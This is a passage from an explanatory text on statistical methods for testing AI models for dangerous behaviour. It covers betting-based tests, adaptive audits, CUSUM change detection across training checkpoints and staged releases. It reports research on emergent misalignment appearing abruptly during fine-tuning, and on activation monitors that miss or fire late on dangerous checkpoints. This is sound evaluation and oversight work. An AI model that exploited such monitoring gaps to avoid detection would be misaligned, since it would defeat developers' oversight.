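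The evaluator starts with a capital of 1 and, before each trial, divides the whole capital between a bet on a dangerous reply and a bet on a clean reply. The odds are fair for a model with a harm rate of 1%, so a winning bet on a dangerous reply pays 100 times the stake and a winning bet on a clean reply pays 1/0.99 times the stake. If the harm rate is 1%, the capital doesn't grow on average, however the evaluator divides it. A capital of 20 is therefore evidence that the harm rate is higher.

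An evaluator who always bets 5% of the capital on a dangerous reply and the rest on a clean one multiplies the capital by 5 after a dangerous reply and by 0.95/0.99 after a clean one. These are the multipliers of Wald's test, so the likelihood ratio is the capital of an evaluator who never changes the stakes. The share bet on a dangerous reply is the evaluator's guess at the harm rate. *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* (2026) points out that any fixed stake loses against some alternatives. Here a 5% stake loses money in the long run if the true rate is between 1% and 2.5%.

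The evaluator can instead set each stake from the results so far. For example, the evaluator could start with 20 imaginary trials, one of which gave a dangerous reply, and before each new trial stake the share of dangerous replies so far, counting the imaginary trials.

| Trial | Share on "dangerous" | Reply | Capital multiplied by | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/20 = 5.0% | clean | 0.960 | 0.96 |
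| 2 | 1/21 = 4.8% | dangerous | 4.76 | 4.57 |
| 3 | 2/22 = 9.1% | clean | 0.918 | 4.20 |
| 4 | 2/23 = 8.7% | clean | 0.922 | 3.87 |
| 5 | 2/24 = 8.3% | clean | 0.926 | 3.58 |
| 6 | 2/25 = 8.0% | clean | 0.929 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 2/26 = 7.7% | clean | 0.932 | 3.10 |
| 8 | 2/27 = 7.4% | dangerous | 7.41 | 23.0 |

The capital passes 20 at trial 8, and the evaluator declares the system dangerous. With a fixed stake of 5%, the same replies would have left the capital at 19.5. Learning the rate also preserves capital when no dangerous replies appear. After 80 clean replies, the estimated rate has fallen to 1%, and the evaluator stops betting with a capital of 0.43. With the fixed stake, the capital would be down to 0.04 by then.

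The alternative harm rate used to score a reply must be chosen before the reply is seen. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) notes that a likelihood ratio is not valid evidence if its numerator uses the alternative that best fits the same data. Suppose we test a harm rate of 1% against higher rates using a single reply. If the reply is dangerous, the best-fitting rate is 100% and the ratio is 100. If it is harmless, the best-fitting rate that isn't below 1% is 1% itself, and the ratio is 1. For a model with a 1% harm rate, the ratio averages 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, whereas a valid ratio would average at most 1.

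*Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) compared ways of setting the stakes in 10,000 simulations. The data had four possible outcomes, and the null hypothesis allowed small deviations from a reference distribution. A gambler who learned the stakes from past data needed 98 observations on average to reach a capital of 20. That was about half the 195 needed with a fixed bet designed for the worst case in a range of alternatives, but nearly twice the 53 needed by a gambler who knew the true distribution.

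### Ville's inequality

The false-alarm limit for all these methods comes from a result Jean Ville published in 1939. Stating it requires two definitions. A supermartingale is a running quantity whose expected next value, given everything seen so far, is never more than its current value. The gambler's capital is a supermartingale when the harm rate is acceptable, since no bet gains anything on average. An e-process is a running quantity that is never negative and whose expected value at stopping is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever the stopping rule. A supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative is an e-process, because choosing when to leave a fair or unfavorable game cannot make it profitable on average.

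Ville's inequality says that the probability of an e-process ever reaching 1/alpha is at most alpha if the null hypothesis is true. The proof is short:

1. Follow this rule: stop as soon as the e-process reaches 1/alpha, or at trial n if it hasn't done so by then.
2. By definition, the expected value on stopping is at most 1.
3. The value on stopping is at least 1/alpha in the runs that reached 1/alpha, and at least 0 in the others. The expected value is therefore at least 1/alpha times the probability of reaching 1/alpha by trial n.
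4. That probability is therefore at most alpha. This is true for every n, so it is also true if testing never ends.

For Wald's likelihood ratio with a boundary of 20, this limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The proof doesn't require constant stakes, so an evaluator can change them, take a break or choose the next prompt based on the last reply. The only requirement is that the multiplier averages at most 1 for every acceptable model, given everything seen so far. Closely related prompts can violate this requirement.

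A second team can also continue where the first stopped. Ramdas and Wang (2024, *Hypothesis testing with e-values*) prove that the product of the two teams' e-processes is again an e-process, even if the second team decided to continue because of the first team's result. Suppose a developer's own testers stop at a capital of 4, and a government institute then runs fresh trials with its own bets and reaches 6. The product is 24, enough for an alarm at the 5% level. Neither team had to fix its number of trials in advance.

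Ramdas and Wang also show that the plain likelihood ratio is the best bet when the dangerous rate is known. If the null hypothesis is "at most 1%" and the true rate is 5%, the likelihood ratio of 5% against 1% makes the logarithm of the capital grow at least as fast on average as any other valid bet. Evaluators need the repairs above only because they don't know the true rate.

Some e-processes are not supermartingales. One example comes from universal inference, a method that Ramdas and Wang describe. Its numerator uses guesses made before each trial, as in the betting game, while its denominator uses the acceptable rate that best fits all the data so far, recalculated after every trial. After the 80 clean replies above, that rate is 0%, so the evidence stands at 0.19 instead of 0.43. Recalculating the rate is unnecessary for yes-or-no outcomes, because a bet that is fair at 1% is already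 valid at every lower rate. It helps with more complicated null hypotheses, where a bet that is fair under one acceptable model may not be valid under the others.

### Why one e-process cannot pass a model

An e-process can provide evidence against its null hypothesis but never a reason to accept it. A capital of 0.04 may mean that the model is acceptable or that the bets were poorly chosen. Shim describes such tests as Wald's test with beta set to zero, which puts the lower boundary at zero, a value the ratio never reaches. On an acceptable model, the test therefore usually runs until the budget for trials runs out. If the evaluator then treats the lack of an alarm as a pass, the probability of passing a dangerous model has no guaranteed limit.

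Forré (2026), in *Type-II Error Bounds for Test Supermartingales from Lower-Tail Hypotheses*, explains that Ville's inequality has no counterpart for missed dangers because a single bad bet can wipe out any amount of accumulated evidence, even when the average growth rate is high. Suppose the first three replies are dangerous and the gambler, going by the raw frequency, stakes everything on the fourth being dangerous too. If it is clean, the capital falls to zero and stays there. The pretend trials in the table prevent this, since after three dangerous replies the stake would be only 4/23, or 17%. Forré shows that limiting the size of the bets can bound the probability of a miss, though it usually slows the test.

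To declare a model acceptable, the evaluator needs a second e-process whose null hypothesis is that the harm rate is at least 5%. The odds are fair at a harm rate of 5%, so a gambler who stakes 99% of the capital on a clean reply and 1% on a dangerous one multiplies it by 1.042 after each clean reply and by 0.2 after each dangerous one. The evaluator can pass the model when the capital reaches 100 times its starting value. If the harm rate is in fact 5% or more, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%.

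This second capital is the inverse of the first likelihood ratio, so running the two together gives Wald's conservative test. But the evaluator can improve either side separately. Suppose half of the second capital bets on a rate of 1% and the other half bets that no dangerous reply will ever come. A model that gives no dangerous replies then passes after 98 trials instead of 112. If it gives one, the second half is lost, and passing takes 169 trials instead of 152. The evaluator doesn't have to correct for running two tests, because a model's harm rate can't be both at most 1% and at least 5%, so at most one of the two verdicts can be wrong.

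### Two null hypotheses for an audit

So far, the evaluator has sampled prompts from one fixed source. A red team instead looks for weak spots and returns to attacks that seem to work, often using only 10 to 50 test cases. The share of dangerous replies it finds is therefore a poor guide to the harm rate in ordinary use.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what can still be concluded from such a search. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. Higher scores are better, so a threshold of 85% correct is a limit of 15% on the failure rate. They set up two opposing null hypotheses, which they call "dueling".

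The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means the audit has found the system unreliable on some sizeable group of inputs. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within m trials and choose only failing groups after that. Rejecting this hypothesis means the system has passed this particular audit.

To test the model's null, the auditor picks a group before each trial, draws an input from it at random, scores the answer, and updates a likelihood ratio, as in Wald's test. Suppose the limit is a 15% failure rate and the auditor uses 30% as the alternative. Each failure doubles the ratio and each success multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. Five failures in a row take the ratio past 20, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the model's null is true, the average multiplier is at most 1 in every group, so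 the auditor can switch groups at will without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

Zhou and colleagues improve this basic test in two ways. One is to estimate the failure rate from earlier results and bet on that, as in the table above. The other allows for an auditor who needs time to find the weak spot. It splits the capital among bets that start at different trials, so that losses during the early search use up only part of the money. (The same device can detect a shift between two versions of a model.)

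The auditor's null is harder to test because it concerns what the auditor will do later. Zhou and colleagues prove that before trial m no valid test can reject it with a probability above alpha, which is no better than guessing. Suppose m is 40 and an auditor has looked only at groups without problems through trial 39. An auditor about to find a failure mode at trial 40 and stay on it could have produced the same results, and for that auditor the null is true. The test therefore starts at trial m, with a likelihood ratio that grows when the answers are good. The audit ends when either ratio reaches 20. As with the two e-processes above, no correction is necessary because the two null hypotheses can't both be true.

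The two hypotheses can, however, both be false if a failure mode exists that the auditor's strategy never finds. Zhou and colleagues prove that the hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit if the auditor's strategy is consistent, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the groups the auditor chooses eventually have average scores below the threshold. Random sampling combined with a model that learns to predict the scores can meet this condition, and so can methods designed to find the worst of many options. With such a strategy, passing the audit would be equivalent to having no failure mode if the budget were large enough, but the proof doesn't establish how large it has to be for a given system.

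### What the experiments found

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Zhou and colleagues simulated whether the system answered each question correctly, so they could give it a weakness in chemistry of a known size. In the most severe version, accuracy was between 25% and 40% in chemistry and at least 85% in biology and physics. They ran each setting 100 times with m set to 40 and a maximum of 250 observations.

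An auditor who knew where the weakness was could reject the null hypothesis for the model after 15 to 25 observations. An adaptive auditor had to find the weakness, and used a small neural network to predict from a question's text whether the system would fail. This auditor detected weaknesses far more often than strategies fixed in advance, such as sampling all subjects equally. The most powerful version both learned the failure rate and spread its bets over different starting points.

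The second experiment used real outputs from a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. Human annotators had checked each note in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, above the threshold of 83%, but agreement fell below the threshold in 11 categories and was only 58% in the worst. A test of average agreement would have passed the system. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the version with both improvements was again the most powerful of the adaptive tests.

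These results support the claim that an audit can reach a rigorous conclusion with as few as 20 observations, but only when the system has a large weakness and the auditor finds it quickly. All the auditors were programs, so the experiments don't show how well human red teams would do.

### Why passing a weak auditor certifies little

In the first experiment, the strategies fixed in advance often missed the weakness in chemistry and rejected the auditor's null, so the flawed system passed. The verdict was correct about those audits, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that the system had no weakness.

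In an extreme case, an auditor asks only biology questions, the system answers 95% of them correctly, and the auditor bets on that figure. The ratio for the auditor's null starts at trial 40 and reaches 20 after about 60 more trials on average. The system therefore passes after about 100 trials, even if it would get most chemistry questions wrong. The 5% error limit still holds because it applies only to the claim that this auditor would find a failure mode and stay on it.

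Stronger auditors needed substantially more observations to pass a system that had no failure mode, because they kept choosing the groups with the lowest scores, where evidence that the system met the threshold built up slowly. A system may therefore pass quickly more because the auditor is weak than because the system is good.

A pass, like any clean result, covers only the kind of inputs tested, which may differ from real use if the auditor writes them. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work. For dangerous capabilities, one could measure it by planting a known weakness in a copy of the model and recording how often the auditor finds it, as a positive control checks a red-teaming procedure. A pass from an auditor who finds nine out of ten planted weaknesses is much stronger evidence than a pass from an auditor nobody has checked.

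## Training checkpoints: when the model changes between tests

The tests described so far apply to a model with fixed weights. During training, though, the weights change continually for weeks or months, and the harm rate can differ from one saved checkpoint to the next. An evaluator who has run a thousand trials on earlier checkpoints is justified in counting them as evidence about the latest one only if the harm rate hasn't changed meaningfully.

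### What evaluation schedules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to a comprehensive assessment whenever a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in full. The policy defined this as either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute counts a better training method as the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain. A thousandfold increase in effective compute across a series of models would trigger about five assessments.

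At the end of each assessment, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer read a report and judged whether the model was far enough below the danger thresholds. If the company could not show that it was, it committed to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, which in Wald's test would mean treating an undecided run as an alarm.

In its notes on earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and then extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. The original policy mentioned a buffer of sixfold further scaling, but the company found that it could not use its techniques to predict confidently whether a model had that much buffer left.

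Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires each company that signs to choose and justify its own "trigger points" for light testing, which it can define by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. The company must also do a full risk assessment at least before release. When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety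 margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment.

Other developers have similar schedules. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine dealt with the timing of evaluations. Microsoft commits to a first-stage assessment at least every six months. The Korean company Naver aims for one every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

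None of these schedules includes a statistical rule for combining results across rounds. They set when a company tests, and people then judge each round of results. They give an evaluator no way to count 100 clean trials from March when testing again in June, and they don't limit the probability of a false alarm over a year of testing.

### A model that turns dangerous partway

Wald's test could supply such a rule, but in the cyberattack example its two hypotheses are that the harm rate is 1% in every trial and that it is 5% in every trial. A model that is acceptable for ten checkpoints and becomes dangerous at the eleventh fits neither.

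A model's behaviour can change abruptly during training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They saved checkpoints about every five steps and scored 720 sentence completions from each model. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no extra misalignment up to step 8 of 40, then its behaviour deteriorated sharply.

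The timing was hard to predict. Across the affected runs, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment ranged from step 8 to step 36. For one model, Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 with one random seed and at step 12 with another. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and most runs never became misaligned. The exact steps are somewhat uncertain because Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe when its difference from the comparison model is not statistically significant, and a small real difference may not reach significance.

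### One running total for the whole of training

The simplest design pools all the checkpoints. The evaluator keeps one running total across them and raises an alarm if the total reaches the upper boundary. The false-alarm guarantee still holds for any number of checkpoints, as long as the harm rate is acceptable at all of them.

The problem is the delay in detecting a change. After 100 clean trials, the log-likelihood ratio is about −4.1. If the model then becomes dangerous, the total rises by 0.0413 per trial on average and has to climb 7.1 to reach the boundary. That takes about 172 trials, compared with 72 for a test that starts from zero. (Overshoot adds about 15 trials to each figure.)

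The delay grows with the number of safe checkpoints tested before the model becomes dangerous. Suppose the evaluator runs 100 trials on each checkpoint, and the first ten checkpoints have the acceptable harm rate of 1%. By then the total has fallen to about −25. If the model becomes dangerous at the eleventh checkpoint, the test would need about 670 more trials to raise the alarm, so the developer would train and save almost seven dangerous checkpoints first.

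These figures assume that the evaluator has removed the lower boundary. Otherwise, 11 more clean replies after the first 100 end the test, and the evaluator declares the system acceptable. But this result only rules out a model that was dangerous in every trial, which is a very weak finding because a harmless first checkpoint is enough to establish it. An alarm from the pooled test is also less informative than usual, because it is evidence only that some checkpoint, not necessarily the latest, had a harm rate above 1%.

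Pooling results across checkpoints makes sense if the evaluator has independent reason to think the model has not changed, for example if two saved copies have identical weights. During training, however, the evaluator usually wants to find out whether the model has changed.

### A fresh test at every checkpoint

The evaluator can instead reset the total to zero at each checkpoint and run Wald's test until it reaches a verdict. Each verdict then concerns the checkpoint under test, which is what a developer needs when deciding whether to release it. Evidence that earlier checkpoints were safe also can't offset evidence that the current one is dangerous.

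The cost is more false alarms. With 20 checkpoints, all acceptable, and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Even at the test's actual false-alarm rate of 2.9%, the chance is about 45%. This assumes fresh prompts at each checkpoint, since reusing prompts makes the results dependent.

An error budget limits the probability of a false alarm across the whole training run. The evaluator sets an overall limit, such as 5%, and gives each checkpoint a share, with the shares adding up to no more than 5%. If each test keeps its false-alarm probability within its share, the probability of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the shares, even if the tests are dependent.

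With 20 planned checkpoints, splitting a 5% false-alarm rate equally gives each test a rate of 0.25% and raises its upper boundary from about 20 to about 400. By Wald's formula, the average number of trials needed rises from 70 to 142 on a dangerous checkpoint, but only from 169 to 185 on an acceptable one, because most tests of acceptable checkpoints end at the lower boundary.

A developer often doesn't know how many checkpoints there will be, but it can choose shares whose sum never exceeds the budget, however long training lasts. It can give checkpoint k a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first and 0.83% for the second, or it can halve the share each time. The table gives the average number of trials needed to raise an alarm on a model with a 5% harm rate, ignoring overshoot.

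| How the evaluator divides the 5% budget | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 10 | Checkpoint 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, 20 checkpoints planned | 145 | 145 | 145 |
| 5%/(k(k + 1)) | 89 | 186 | 219 |
| Half the previous share | 89 | 240 | 408 |

Halving is a poor choice for a long run because it leaves almost none of the budget for the later checkpoints, where a more capable model is more likely to be dangerous. The evaluator can also give larger shares to the checkpoints where they expect danger. For example, they could reserve half the budget for the final checkpoint and divide the rest equally among the other 19. The final test then needs about 89 trials to raise an alarm, and each earlier test needs about 161. The evaluator must set the shares before seeing any results.

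The limit on missed dangers does not need to be divided this way if the developer releases only the last checkpoint. If that checkpoint's harm rate is 5% or more, its chance of passing its own test is at most about 1%. A model that became dangerous earlier and stayed dangerous would also have to pass every test in between.

Testing every checkpoint to a verdict is expensive. With equal shares, 20 acceptable checkpoints take about 3,700 trials in total for each capability, or $37,000 at $10 a trial. The developer also has to either pause training until each test finishes or continue training before the verdict is in.

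When the aim is only to raise alarms, the evaluator can use the same budget more efficiently by combining evidence across checkpoints. In the terms of the betting game, the evaluator starts a new bet at each checkpoint, with starting capital equal to that checkpoint's share of the total, and keeps all the earlier bets running. The alarm comes when the bets' combined capital reaches 20. It never comes later than under separate tests with the same shares, and it can come sooner because evidence from one dangerous checkpoint still counts at the next. Zhou and colleagues' auditor used this method while searching for a weak spot.

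### Change detection with Page's CUSUM

If training has no planned end, an evaluator who divides a fixed lifetime false-alarm probability among checkpoints must eventually give them smaller shares, so later changes take longer to detect. Change detection avoids this by limiting how often false alarms happen instead of the probability of ever having one. It looks for a shift from acceptable to dangerous at an unknown moment.

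The standard method is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for monitoring industrial production. It uses the same log-likelihood ratio as Wald's test, with one change. The total can never fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + change from this trial)

The evaluator raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. There is no lower boundary. While the model is acceptable, the total stays near zero, so earlier safe results do not delay the alarm if the model later becomes dangerous.

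Suppose the first 100 replies are clean, and dangerous replies then come at trials 110, 125, 150, 160 and 170. With a threshold of 5.0, the test goes as follows.

| Trial with a dangerous reply | CUSUM total | Pooled total |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1.61 | −2.89 |
| 125 | 2.64 | −1.85 |
| 150 | 3.26 | −1.23 |
| 160 | 4.50 | 0.00 |
| 170 | 5.74 (alarm) | 1.24 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at trial 170. By then the pooled total is 1.24, well below its boundary of 2.99, even though 7% of the last 70 replies were dangerous.

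### How often CUSUM raises a false alarm

If it runs long enough, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm on an acceptable model. The useful measure is therefore the average number of trials before one occurs. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that this average is at least e^h. The argument uses only Wald's bound:

1. Each time the total is at zero, a new Wald test in effect begins, with its lower boundary at zero and its upper boundary at h.
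2. On an acceptable model, each of these tests has a probability of at most e^(−h) of ending at the upper boundary.
3. On average, it therefore takes at least e^h such tests to produce a false alarm.
4. Each test takes at least one trial, so the average number of trials is also at least e^h.

To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 trials between false alarms, the evaluator sets the threshold h to ln 10,000, or 9.21. When the model turns dangerous, the alarm comes after roughly 220 trials on average. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 to the threshold and about 56 trials to the delay.

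Lorden's bound is very conservative in this example. It counts every test as one trial, but a test that begins with a dangerous reply usually lasts dozens of trials before the total returns to zero, and overshoot makes false alarms rarer still. Calculated directly, the average at a threshold of 9.21 is well over half a million trials between false alarms. An evaluator who wants a true average of about 10,000 can lower the threshold to about 5.0, a likelihood ratio of 150. This halves the delay, as the table shows.

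| Harm rate | Average trials to an alarm, threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | about 10,000 |
| 2.5% | about 480 |
| 5% | about 110 |
| 20% | about 20 |

CUSUM also detects the intermediate rate of 2.5%, though slowly. This matters because a harm rate may rise gradually over several checkpoints instead of jumping from 1% to 5%.

In 1986, George Moustakides proved a result for CUSUM similar to Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem: among all procedures with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay. The worst case is when the results just before the change are least helpful, which for CUSUM means that its total is at zero when the model turns dangerous. The proof assumes independent trials and known harm rates before and after the change, but an evaluator rarely knows the rate after the change. Using a mixture of several dangerous rates, as in the test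 for a fixed model, can make a wrong guess about that rate matter less.

The right threshold depends on the length of training. Twenty checkpoints with 100 trials each make 2,000 trials. If false alarms come once every 10,000 trials on average, the chance of one during a run in which every checkpoint is acceptable is about 18%. That is reasonable if an alarm only leads to closer testing. If an alarm stops a training run costing millions of dollars, the evaluator will want a higher threshold. Raising it to about 6.3 lowers the chance to about 5% and lengthens the average delay to about 145 trials.

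CUSUM can't be used to show that a model is acceptable, because its total is zero after a single clean reply as well as after many. A sensible plan for the cyberattack example would use CUSUM during training, with perhaps 100 trials at each checkpoint, and then run a fresh two-boundary test on the checkpoint the developer means to release. On an acceptable training run, that takes about 2,200 trials, compared with 3,700 for testing every checkpoint to a verdict. The developer would be less sure about the intermediate checkpoints, which matters if staff already use them inside the company.

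### When the tests fall behind the model

All three designs assume that the tests detect the danger when it appears. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when tests miss it. The paper places AI capabilities on a single scale of danger from 0 to 10 and lets the true level rise steadily over time. At each level, the detection rate is high if evaluators have many good tests and low if they have few. The estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test has detected.

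Suppose a policy sets a danger threshold at level 5. If the detection rate is a constant k per level, the probability that testing has not detected the crossing by the time the true level reaches y is e^(−k(y − 5)). With a rate of 2, the average lag is half a level. With a rate of 0.5, it is 1.5 levels, and there is an 8% chance that testing has not detected the crossing by level 10.

The more worrying case is that evaluators have good tests only for today's models. Bova and colleagues let the detection rate drop to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had the resources to design harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises from about 0.1 to 0.4 in the weaker scenario, but is still about 0.1 in the scenario with the higher rate, because one level of good testing beyond the threshold catches most crossings. If the threshold is at a level where the detection rate is already low,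 the chance of missing it exceeds 0.8 in both scenarios.

The average lag can hide this failure. In the weaker scenario, it falls from 1.5 levels to 1.27 when testing is reduced, because it includes only the crossings that testing eventually detects. A developer who reported only how quickly it had caught past dangers could seem to be improving while missing more of them.

Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration. They assume that tests never give false positives, so their model can't be used to weigh false alarms against delay, but it is useful for deciding where to focus when writing tests. CUSUM's average delay of 110 trials assumes that the share of dangerous replies rises to 5% once the AI system is dangerous. If most of the test requests are too easy to reveal the new capability, the measured rate might rise only to 2.5%, and the delay would be more than four times as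 long. Evaluators therefore need some test items beyond the level they currently expect the system to reach.

### Cheaper signals at each checkpoint

Running and grading hundreds of replies at every checkpoint takes a lot of time and computation, so researchers have looked for signals they can read from inside the model. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor of this kind for four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they found seven directions in its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction.

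They then trained a statistical model to predict the share of misaligned answers from these seven movements, using checkpoints from four sets of fine-tuning data. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (about four) and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (about five).

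These error rates are per checkpoint, and a false alarm is more likely over a whole run. Each run had 13 checkpoints, so if the errors were independent, a run that stayed safe throughout would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors on neighbouring checkpoints probably cluster, so the true figure is likely lower, but a developer would still have to set the monitor's threshold for the run as a whole.

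The low miss rate per checkpoint is also less reassuring than it seems, because the monitor most needs to fire by the time the model turns dangerous. In 4 of the 24 dangerous runs (17%), it fired only after that point or not at all. The miss rate per checkpoint is much lower, probably because most dangerous checkpoints come well after the turning point, when the model has changed a great deal and is easy to flag.

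Nghiem and colleagues propose using the monitor to decide when to run a resource-intensive behavioural test. That is a sound use, since a false alarm only leads to some extra trials. They warn that the monitor may need recalibrating for a different architecture, training method or length of training, or if the model starts out misaligned. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also shift the activations substantially, so the size of the shift alone cannot identify a dangerous model.

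Some signals move in the wrong direction. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small image-recognition networks on synthetic pictures with known properties, such as total brightness, and measured at each checkpoint how well those properties could be read from the network. In nine of ten standard runs, the network learned the properties and then abruptly lost part of what it had learned, while the training loss, the usual measure of progress, kept falling. Kakati also tracked 11 signals computed without knowing the right answers, and eight of them looked better in the runs that declined than in those that did not.

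Kakati applied CUSUM and two similar methods to every signal: the exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent observations more weight, and the Page–Hinkley test, which looks for a lasting departure from the running average. Even the best combinations of signal and method, which Kakati picked after seeing the results, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases. They also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. A developer who has to choose a combination in advance should expect to do worse.

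The study tested small image networks for a loss of learned information, so its rate of 9 in 26 doesn't apply to tests for dangerous capabilities. Kakati also set the alarm thresholds using runs on differently distributed pictures, which may have made the thresholds less accurate. But the failure isn't evidence against using CUSUM on graded replies. CUSUM's short delay depends on observations that become more probable under H1 when the model turns dangerous, and most of the study's signals kept improving instead.

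One signal did catch most of the declines in time, with few false alarms. Kakati had computed it by mistake, using groups of pictures in which the shapes varied while the brightness stayed the same. Developers training on real data can't build such groups because they don't know in advance which properties matter. An evaluator using a signal that is easy to compute should first check it on training runs where the model is known to have turned dangerous, and keep grading some replies at each checkpoint in case the signal fails.

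## Deployment stages and successive model updates

Developers often release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then to invited testers, then to paying customers, and finally to the public. Wald's test can guide the decision at each stage. The developer widens access if the likelihood ratio reaches the lower boundary, withdraws the model if it reaches the upper one, and leaves access as it is and keeps watching while the ratio is in between.

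### A staged release as a series of tests

After release, each conversation with a user is a trial, and its outcome is dangerous if it leads to harm that someone reports or a monitor detects. Suppose the acceptable rate is 1 harmful conversation in 10,000 and the dangerous rate is 5 in 10,000. With the same error limits as in the cyberattack example, the boundaries stay at 2.99 and −4.55 on the logarithmic scale. A harmful conversation still adds 1.61 to the total, but a harmless one now subtracts only 0.0004. Access widens after about 11,400 harmless conversations in a row. The developer withdraws the model if two harmful conversations occur within the first 580, three within 4,600 or four within 8,600. At 1,000 conversations a day, an acceptable model needs about two and a half weeks on average to reach the next stage.

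The running total should restart at zero at each stage because the users change. Few invited testers want to attack a power station, but the public includes some people who do. This change of users is also a weakness of the scheme, because a result at the lower boundary applies to the people who already have access, while the developer is deciding whether to admit others. Widening access therefore always goes beyond the evidence, and the developer can limit the damage only by widening it in small steps and watching whether the total reaches the upper boundary in the next stage.

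Drug makers have run large trials this way. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial that Merck began in 2001. An earlier vaccine against the same virus had caused about one extra case of intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction, per 10,000 recipients, and its maker had withdrawn it. After every confirmed case in Merck's trial, a monitoring board checked whether the split of cases between the vaccine and placebo groups had reached an unsafe boundary. To pass, the trial had to show with 95% confidence that the vaccine raised the risk no more than tenfold. This limit was stricter than it sounds, because the planners expected only about eight cases, and with eight cases the vaccine group could have no more than four.

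The investigators planned to enrol 60,000 infants, then add groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000, until the evidence was sufficient. The evidence was insufficient at 60,000, so they enrolled 10,000 more, and the vaccine passed. A fixed-size design would have needed about 85,000 infants. In simulations, the trial stopped a harmless vaccine 6% of the time and almost always stopped one that raised the risk sixfold. It would have stopped a vaccine like the withdrawn one 85% to 91% of the time.

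A developer can also hold a model back for a fixed time. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Outsiders can easily check such a rule, and it gives testers time to work, but the length of the wait doesn't depend on what the testers find. A developer could combine the two approaches by waiting until at least 14 days have passed and the total has reached the lower boundary.

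### The cost of watching a model in use

Each additional trial uses computing time and a grader's attention, and after release it can also harm someone. With the rates above, a dangerous model causes between four and five harmful conversations on average before the test raises an alarm. That average is the harm rate multiplied by the average number of conversations, so by Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem no test with the same error rates can make it smaller.

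The harm does affect where the upper boundary should be. At even odds, the earlier formula for the best upper boundary, A = F × I1 / c, weighs the cost of a false alarm, F, against the cost of a trial, c. If one harmful conversation does harm D, each conversation with a dangerous model costs 0.0005 × D on average. The average rise in the total per conversation, I1, is about 0.0004, which gives

A ≈ 0.8 × F / D

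Setting the upper boundary at 19.8 therefore implies that wrongly withdrawing an acceptable model is as bad as about 24 harmful conversations. If a wrong withdrawal is only as bad as five harmful conversations, perhaps because it takes the service offline for a day, the boundary falls to about 4. A single harmful conversation among the first 500 is then enough to withdraw the model.

These calculations assume that reports arrive immediately. If they take a week, a dangerous model used in 1,000 conversations a day causes three or four harmful ones before the developer hears of the first. At 100,000 conversations a day, it causes about 350. This delay is a strong argument for keeping early stages small.

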